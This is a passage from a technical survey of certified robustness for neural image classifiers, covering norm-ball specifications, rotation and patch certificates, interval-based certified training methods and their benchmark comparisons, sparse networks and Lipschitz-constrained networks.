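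Training a second network to judge whether two images look alike does not avoid this difficulty. Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker could fool both networks at once, and that a certificate that depended on the second network would be unsound. They conclude that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. They defend norm balls as a minimal requirement, because a classifier should at least give the same output when people cannot see the change to its input.

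This defence works only while ε is small enough. Tramèr and colleagues show that any fixed ε fails in one of two ways when the norm does not match human judgement. If ε is below the smallest change that alters the true class, the network may still react to larger changes that people would ignore. If ε is above it, the ball contains inputs of another class. The size of that smallest change also differs between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so a single ε for a whole dataset may be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

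### Attacks that leave the ball

A certificate in one norm gives only limited protection in another. Cullen and colleagues derive a general conversion for inputs with $d$ coordinates. A certified radius $r_p$ in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius in the ℓq norm of

$$r_q = \min\big(1,\ d^{\,1/q - 1/p}\big)\, r_p,$$

where 1/∞ counts as 0. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1. The corners of the ball are 2.8 away in the ℓ2 norm, but changing a single pixel by 0.11 is enough to leave it. The conversion cannot be improved without more information about the network. For the small network, the closest misclassified inputs are next to (1, −0.75), where only one coordinate has changed, so the critical radius is 0.75 in both norms.

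Many realistic changes are large in every norm. Shifting a digit by one pixel turns black pixels white along the edges of its strokes, so even a certificate for ε = 0.4 does not cover it. Mangal and colleagues list attacks with physical objects, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and stickers that cause a vehicle to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They acknowledge the common criticism that the norm ball is too weak a model of attackers, because it excludes changes they can make, and also too strong, because it assumes they control every pixel separately. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a paper on certified training, warns that high certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change.

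### Certificates for rotations and patches

A verifier can handle rotations by treating the angle, rather than the pixels, as the unknown. Mangal and colleagues describe this as bounding the transformation's parameters in a norm ball, which lets researchers reuse many existing verification techniques.

In the small network, rotating (1, 0) around the origin by an angle θ gives the input (cos θ, sin θ). The ℓ∞ certificate of 0.75 covers rotations of up to 48.6° in either direction, because sin 48.6° ≈ 0.75. By direct calculation, the margin is smallest at −45°, where it is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.086. The class therefore stays the same under every rotation, including a half turn, which moves the input by 2 in the ℓ∞ norm.

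A verifier can prove this by dividing the range of angles into small pieces and enclosing each piece in a box:

1. For angles from −50° to −40°, $x_1$ lies between 0.643 and 0.766 and $x_2$ between −0.766 and −0.643.
2. Over this box, $h_1$ is at least 0 and $h_2$ is at most 1.532, so the margin is only known to be at least −0.032. The proof fails because the box contains inputs that are not rotations of (1, 0).
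3. The verifier splits the range at −45°. In both halves $h_2$ is at most 1.473, and the margin is at least 0.027.

Rotating an image is more complicated because strokes move to positions between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. Each pixel then becomes a non-linear function of the angle, which the verifier has to bound before it can propagate those bounds through the network. Splitting is still practical because there is only one angle to split, compared with 784 pixels, but the number of pieces multiplies with each additional parameter. Rotations of up to 30° in either direction, split into pieces of 0.1°, need 600 boxes. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts, with 100 pieces each, raises this to 6 million.

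A certificate covers only the transformations in its specification. A proof for rotations does not cover a rotation followed by slight noise unless the verifier includes the noise in its boxes. Every rotation in the certified range must also preserve the true class. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so proving that the network labels a 6 as a 6 at every angle would also prove that it mislabels some of the rotated images.

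Patch attacks require a different kind of region, since the attacker may change a few neighbouring pixels by any amount. On a 28 × 28 image, a 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions. A verifier could certify an image by proving robustness for each position, with those 25 pixels free to vary from 0 to 1. For larger images and patches, this requires a lot of computation. Masking defences hide parts of the image instead. If a mask covers the whole patch, the clean and attacked images are identical after masking and get the same prediction. The defence can build a guarantee from the predictions under many masks.

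*MRCert* takes this approach and separately measures how often a defence certifies clean images and how often it certifies images that already contain a patch. The second measure matters more in deployment, where nobody knows whether an image is clean, but it cannot be obtained for one of the older defences in the comparison. The two measures can rank defences differently. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 1.7% fewer clean images than another defence, VOT, but did 3.5% better on attacked ones.

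### Proofs for wider safety claims

Some researchers hope that proofs could support much broader claims about AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that such a proof applies to the model rather than the world, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats, which involve people and biology, accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Work on local robustness partly supports both sides. Mangal and colleagues cite studies of machines steered by cameras, in which a more accurate image classifier allowed stronger formal guarantees for the whole system, so a proof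 about a system can use what is known about one component. But the MNIST experiments support Dickson's caution, because even "the same digit" was hard to specify for images of 784 pixels. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues would need more reliable specifications of harm than this, and a model of the world accurate enough for the proof to matter.

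## How training changes what can be certified

The weights of a network determine how far each input is from a misclassification and how much of that distance a verifier can certify. Consider a network with a single hidden unit and the scores $A = 1.5$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2)$. At (1, 0) it has the same margin as the small network, 1.5, and the same critical radius, 0.75. But interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2ε on B's score, so it certifies the full 0.75, twice the radius it certifies for the small network. Training can therefore raise certified accuracy by enlarging the critical radii or by finding weights that give the verifier tighter bounds.

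### Three losses for one input

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a training input. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes depends only on the margin $m$:

$$\ell(m) = \ln\big(1 + e^{-m}\big).$$

With more classes, the sum of $e^{-(f_y - f_j)}$ over all wrong classes $j$ replaces $e^{-m}$. The main training methods apply this loss to different margins:

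- Standard training uses the margin $m(x)$ at the training input itself.
- Adversarial training uses $m(x_{\text{adv}})$, where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the worst input that an attack has found in the norm ball.
- Certified training uses a lower bound $\underline{m}_\varepsilon(x)$ on the margin over the whole ball, which a fast verifier computes.

The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst loss in the ball lies between the other two:

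$$\ell\big(m(x_{\text{adv}})\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(m(x')\big) \;\le\; \ell\big(\underline{m}_\varepsilon(x)\big).$$

For the small network at (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, the margins for standard, adversarial and certified training are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 if the verifier uses intervals. The corresponding losses are 0.20, 0.47 and 0.97. The one-unit network has the same standard and adversarial losses, but its certified loss is 0.47. Only certified training would therefore move the weights towards the network that is easier to verify.

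### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training does little to enlarge the critical radius once the training inputs are classified correctly. Multiplying both scores of the small network by 10 reduces its loss at (1, 0) from 0.20 to 0.0000003, but the critical radius stays at 0.75. The loss also does nothing to keep units stable. Salman and colleagues' fully-connected MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had both weaknesses at ε = 0.05, where it was easy to attack and hard to verify.

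Adversarial training usually finds $x_{\text{adv}}$ by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. The training step then changes the weights to reduce the loss at the resulting input. This pushes the boundary away from the training inputs, but only near the perturbed inputs the attack finds. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points. An exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size, ε = 0.1, that changed the prediction to a two.

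Adversarially trained networks are much harder to attack than ordinary ones, but verifiers can prove very little about their robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports results for seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where ε = 2/255 means that each colour value can change by up to two of its 255 steps. At that ε, one adversarially trained network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of the test images, but a complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and zero.

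Unstable units are part of the reason. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for certified training, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated their number in convolutional MNIST networks by adding noise to each image 50 times and counting the units that switched on or off. Adversarial training greatly reduced the share of such units compared with standard training. Interval training reduced it much further, to about a third of the level left by a leading adversarial method at ε = 0.1. Adversarial training makes verification somewhat easier as a side effect, but it still leaves too many unstable units in networks of this size for a complete verifier.

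### Training on interval bounds

Certified training usually obtains its lower bound from interval propagation, which is cheap enough to repeat at every training step. Gowal and colleagues made the method work in 2018 by mixing two losses,

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(m(x)\big) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell\big(\underline{m}_\varepsilon(x)\big),$$

and changing both κ and ε during training. At the start κ = 1 and ε = 0, so training begins in the standard way. ε then grows slowly to its target while κ falls, in their experiments to ½.

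They found training unstable without this schedule. The intervals in an untrained network widen from layer to layer, so at the full ε the bound would mostly reflect this looseness rather than how well the network separates the classes. Increasing ε slowly lets the weights adapt while the bound is still informative. The target ε can also be larger than the one used for testing, which in their experience helped the network generalise to new images.

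Later work shortened the schedule. Mao and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues (2021) with scaling the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a steady rate, adding a penalty that controls how many units are active, and placing a normalisation step before each ReLU. All the leading interval methods now use these changes.

Interval training restricts the weights heavily, because interval bounds are accurate only if the errors from ignoring shared inputs stay small. Mao and colleagues measure this accuracy with propagation tightness, the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds in a linear approximation of the network. It is ½ for the small network with both units active, since the margin varies by 2ε in each direction and the interval bounds allow 4ε. A value near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost as tight as possible, but few weight settings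 achieve this, and the ones that classify best may not be among them. Interval training also switches off many units, which makes them stable but leaves fewer active units to distinguish between classes.

Interval training makes robustness very easy to prove. For Mao and colleagues' interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, attacks failed on 56.10% of the test images and the verifier proved robustness for 55.99%, leaving only 0.11% undecided. However, the network classified only 67.5% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 91.3% for the same architecture with standard training.

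Gowal and colleagues reduced the share of MNIST test images that could not be certified as correctly classified at ε = 0.3 from 19.3% to 8.1%, and the share for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 78.2% to 68.0%. Their networks were mostly convolutional, with two or three fully-connected layers at the end.

### The paradox of certified training

Training with interval bounds often gives better networks than training with bounds that are far tighter on ordinary networks, even though a tighter bound should restrict the weights less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional MNIST network with each of five relaxations. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate network with standard training, as the area under the curve of the certified share of images against ε.

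| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified at ε = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| Intervals for unstable units, formulas for the rest (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Zonotopes or Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The ranking must come from how training searches for weights, not from a lack of suitable weights. If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, for any given weights. The best weights for the looser relaxation would therefore do at least as well with the tighter one. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem, and it applies to hBox, which is strictly tighter than intervals.

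They identify two causes. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. CROWN has this problem because it chooses between slopes 0 and 1 for the lower line of each unstable unit. Suppose the first unit of the small network has a bias $b$, so that $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + b)$, and take ε = 0.6. For $b$ just above −1, CROWN uses slope 1 and its bound on the margin is about −0.8. For $b$ just below −1, it uses slope 0 and the bound is −0.7. Lowering $b$ past −1 would improve the bound by 0.1, but the gradient just above −1 points toward a larger $b$, because the bound rises with $b$ when the slope is 1. The interval bound is −0.7 on both sides, so it doesn't jump.

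The other cause is sensitivity, which is how far the loss departs from a straight line as the weights change. Intervals use only sums, products with weights and the ReLU. In Fast-Lin, both lines have the slope $u/(u - l)$, where $u$ and $l$ depend on the weights of all the earlier layers, and the backward substitution multiplies these ratios across layers. The gradient then describes the loss accurately only for very small steps. This would explain why Fast-Lin and zonotopes do badly even though Jovanović and colleagues do not list their bounds as discontinuous.

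Earlier explanations were less complete. Some researchers suspected that tight relaxations restrict the weights too much, but did not investigate further. Lee and colleagues (2021) analysed the smoothness of the loss, but Jovanović and colleagues point out that this theory assumes a continuity that CROWN and hBox lack. The explanation based on continuity and sensitivity fits the table better, though the properties are hard to test one at a time because when Jovanović and colleagues modified a relaxation to improve one, another often got worse.

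Later researchers tried to fix the loss itself. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) starts from the same diagnosis and looks for a loss that has tight bounds and varies smoothly with the weights. For example, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights turns a jump in the loss into a slope. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this work but still found intervals the most effective relaxation for training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods are based on interval propagation.

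The paradox does not always hold. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, did better than plain intervals at ε = 2/255 but worse at 8/255.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

The most successful recent methods keep intervals but apply them less strictly. An attack underestimates the worst loss and intervals overestimate it, so a mixture can be closer to the truth than either. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses, known as a convex combination because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

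$$(1 - \alpha)\,\ell\big(m(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(\underline{m}_\varepsilon(x)\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. For the small network at ε = 0.5, α = ½ gives a loss of 0.72. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins before applying the loss. In the same example, the average margin is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69.

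SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), runs the attack first and then propagates intervals from a smaller box around the result. If the sides of this box are τ times as long as those of the norm ball, the small network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.5 works as follows:

1. The attack lowers $x_2$ to −0.5, where the margin is 0.5.
2. For τ = 0.2, SABR places a box with $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and −0.3. The box stays inside the norm ball and contains the attacked input.
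3. Over this box, $h_1$ is at least 0.4 and $h_2$ is at most 1.6, so the margin used for training is 0.3.

The calculation gives 0.5 − τ, which falls from the attacked margin at τ = 0 to the full interval bound at τ = 1. A third method, TAPS, uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the second, so that their errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's smaller box.

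Neither SABR nor the averages guarantee an upper bound on the worst loss, because the attack may miss the worst input. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks every test image over the full norm ball after training, and only its proofs count towards certified accuracy. However, networks trained with the mixed losses are harder to verify. In Mao and colleagues' experiments with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, attacks failed on 67.7% of the test images and the verifier certified 64.4%. That left 3.3% undecided, compared with 0.1% for interval training, but the certified share was more than eight percentage points higher than with interval training.

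### Results under equal conditions

Researchers had long compared new methods with published figures for old ones, even when the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, tuned each one, and used the same verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled normalisation during training. All the networks below use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional design. Each cell gives clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

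| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.5 / ≈0 | 99.4 / ≈0 | 88.7 / ≈0 | 78.7 / ≈0 | 46.8 / ≈0 |
| Intervals | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
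| TAPS | 99.2 / 98.5 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| STAPS | 99.1 / 98.5 | 98.7 / 93.6 | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

The zeros for adversarial training are rough estimates. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on ten images per network, and it proved none of them robust. That result is consistent with a true share of provably robust images of up to about 26%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* used a larger sample and reports 17.4% for a similar Tiny ImageNet network.

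On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point from the 99.5% that standard training reaches. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy falls from 91.3% with standard training to 78.7% with adversarial training (PGD) and 54.3% with MTL-IBP. Yet the PGD and MTL-IBP networks withstand attacks on almost the same share of images, 35.9% and 36.0%. Most of the accuracy loss therefore comes from making robustness provable rather than from making the network resist known attacks. A stronger adversarial method in the same benchmark withstood attacks on 42.5% of the images with a clean accuracy of 79.0%, so certified training also sacrificed some robustness.

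Much of the earlier progress at larger ε disappears when the methods are compared under equal conditions. The next table gives MTL-IBP's lead over interval training in certified accuracy, in percentage points, first from the published figures that Mao and colleagues collected and then from their own experiments.

| Setting | Published lead | Lead under equal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
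| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, roughly three quarters of the published lead came from tuning and evaluation rather than from the new loss. On colour images at the smaller ε, most of the lead came from the loss itself. The remaining 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are probably noise, since repeated runs of CC-IBP, a similar method, gave a 95% confidence interval of ±0.39 points around an average of 34.9%.

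Propagation tightness partly explains this pattern. When ε was small, the networks with the best certified accuracy had a tightness close to 0, so training had restricted their weights least. When ε was larger, tightness was much higher in all the networks and had no clear relation to certified accuracy. At these larger values, relaxing the restriction gains accuracy on some images but makes others impossible to certify.

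The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, all six certified training methods failed to certify 452 of the 10,000 test images, and all six succeeded on 9,180. Mao and colleagues calculate that these counts would have been 0 and 6,816 if the failures had been independent. Some images may be hard to certify with any current method.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

A single pair of accuracies can make one method look better than another because its designers chose a different balance between them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead compared Pareto fronts, the sets of results for which neither accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. For each method and dataset, an automatic search trained networks with 300 combinations of settings. Fast incomplete verifiers guided the search, and α,β-CROWN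 then checked representatives of the best networks, which were again mostly CNN7.

The search improved on nearly all the published results, including those of Mao and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR gained more than one percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy over the previous best results, and CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both measures. SABR tended to be better when clean accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy mattered more. At ε = 8/255, every method contributed to the combined front, and interval training from 2018 was still among the best choices for high clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger ε has been only marginal since interval training began.

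Part of the improvement for the older methods came from restoring the gradual shift from the standard to the certified loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. In the search, the best value of one setting often depended on several others, so tuning them one by one would have missed the best combinations.

Published accuracies are probably somewhat too high for all these methods, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a held-out fifth of the training images to choose settings, and the resulting fronts were worse throughout. Training on fewer images may explain some of the difference, but choosing the best of hundreds of networks on the test set would inflate the results anyway.

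One recent method reduces the loss of clean accuracy in certified training by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that keeps the values in the last hidden layer close to the teacher's. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy did not change significantly. The teachers were still more accurate on clean images, by almost seven points at 2/255 and by 23 points at 8/255.

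### Penalties on unstable units

If the number of unstable units limits a complete verifier, training can reduce that number directly. A unit whose input lies between $l$ and $u$ is unstable exactly when $lu$ is negative, so a penalty that grows as $lu$ falls below zero pushes the unit towards a fixed sign. Gowal and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Xiao and colleagues, later published in 2019, which aims to leave a mixed-integer solver fewer integer variables to branch on. The method reached the best certified accuracy of its time, although nothing computed during training indicated what the solver would prove.

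Such a penalty does not by itself move the decision boundary away from the inputs. A constant classifier could have no unstable units at all. IBP-R, a later method by De Palma and colleagues, therefore adds the penalty to adversarial training:

$$\ell\big(m(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda\,R_\varepsilon(x),$$

where $R_\varepsilon(x)$ measures the area of the relaxations. For the triangle around one unstable ReLU, that area is $u|l|/2$. It is zero for a stable unit and 0.22 for each unit of the small network at ε = 0.6. In this loss, the adversarial term enlarges the critical radius and the penalty makes it easier to prove. On convolutional CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, IBP-R reached a clean accuracy of 79.6% and a certified accuracy of 60.8%, about two and a half points below MTL-IBP in the same experiments. It did much worse at 8/255.

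### Sparse networks

Removing weights can also make proofs easier. A relaxation accumulates error wherever uncertain values add up, so a unit with fewer inputs usually has tighter bounds. The one-unit network from the start of this section does not use $x_1$, and interval bounds are exact for it.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, apply this idea to networks that have already been trained. For each layer in turn, a linear program finds new weights and biases with the smallest possible sum of absolute values, which tends to set many of them to zero. The new layer has to meet three conditions for every image in a validation set:

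- Each unit's output stays within a fixed distance of its old value.
- Each unit stays on or off as before.
- The class stays the same, and the correct class leads by at least a chosen amount.

Fixing each unit as on or off makes the network linear at each of these images, so an ordinary linear program is enough. The conditions hold only at the validation images, so they do not guarantee the same accuracy on new images or cover the norm balls, which a verifier still has to check.

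The MNIST experiments are among the few in this area that use fully-connected networks. They cover networks with two to eight hidden layers of 50 to 500 units, two of them adversarially trained, and the sparse versions were about as accurate as the originals. Baninajjar and colleagues report that verification took as little as a third of the time and succeeded on up to 76 times as many images. The 76-fold increase starts from a very low baseline, since they used 200 test images and the original network can therefore have been verified on at most two. It still shows that the method can turn a network with almost no provable images into one with proofs for dozens.

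The sparse networks also had up to 46 times as many proofs as networks made sparse by removing their smallest weights, so sparsity alone does not explain the gain. Requiring a lead for the correct class may also have enlarged the critical radii. We cannot tell from the number of proofs how much of the gain came from greater robustness and how much from easier verification, because both increase that number.

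### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A Lipschitz bound gives useful certificates only if the product of the layer norms is small, and training can enforce this. Most networks trained this way limit each layer's ℓ2 norm to 1, so no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 times the distance the input moves, so an input with margin $m$ has a certified ℓ2 radius of $m/\sqrt{2}$.

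Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the limit on a weight matrix $W$. One adds a penalty such as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big\|W^\top W - I\big\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$, times β/2. It is zero when $W$ is orthogonal, meaning that the layer preserves all distances. The penalty only brings $W$ close to this state, so the norm still has to be computed before issuing certificates. A second approach calculates $W$ from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. The third uses an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices. All three are simplest for fully-connected layers, and convolutions need additional techniques.

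The small network shows why orthogonal layers help. Its first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so it stretches every direction equally, including the one to which the next layer is most sensitive. With both units active, the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms therefore equals the network's actual ℓ2 sensitivity, and the certified ℓ2 radius of 0.75 at (1, 0) is exact.

The constraint makes the certificate easy to compute, but the margins also have to be large. For a target ℓ2 radius of ε, one suitable loss is

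$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - m(x)\big),$$

which is zero once the input has the desired certificate. Other versions subtract √2 ε from the correct score and then apply cross-entropy, or add an extra class for abstaining. Because the scores cannot grow by scaling up the weights, training can increase a margin only by moving the boundary further away or by making the scores change faster near the input, up to the limit. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary one, a margin of 10.2 disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24.

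The constraint also limits which functions a network can represent. A plain ReLU network whose layers cannot enlarge distances cannot compute $|x|$ without flattening it somewhere. Designers avoid this by replacing the ReLU with a function that sorts small groups of values, or by adding connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Clean accuracy still falls, and it falls further with losses that aim for larger radii. More data helps. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight points in certified accuracy from training on generated images, and a study of CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

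These networks are strongest in the ℓ2 norm, but some use layers designed for ℓ∞. De Palma notes that the ℓ∞ networks do better than ReLU networks with certified training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where interval methods have made little progress, and suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits there. These networks' certificates depend on a correct value for each layer's norm. Power iteration, a common method for computing the ℓ2 norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.
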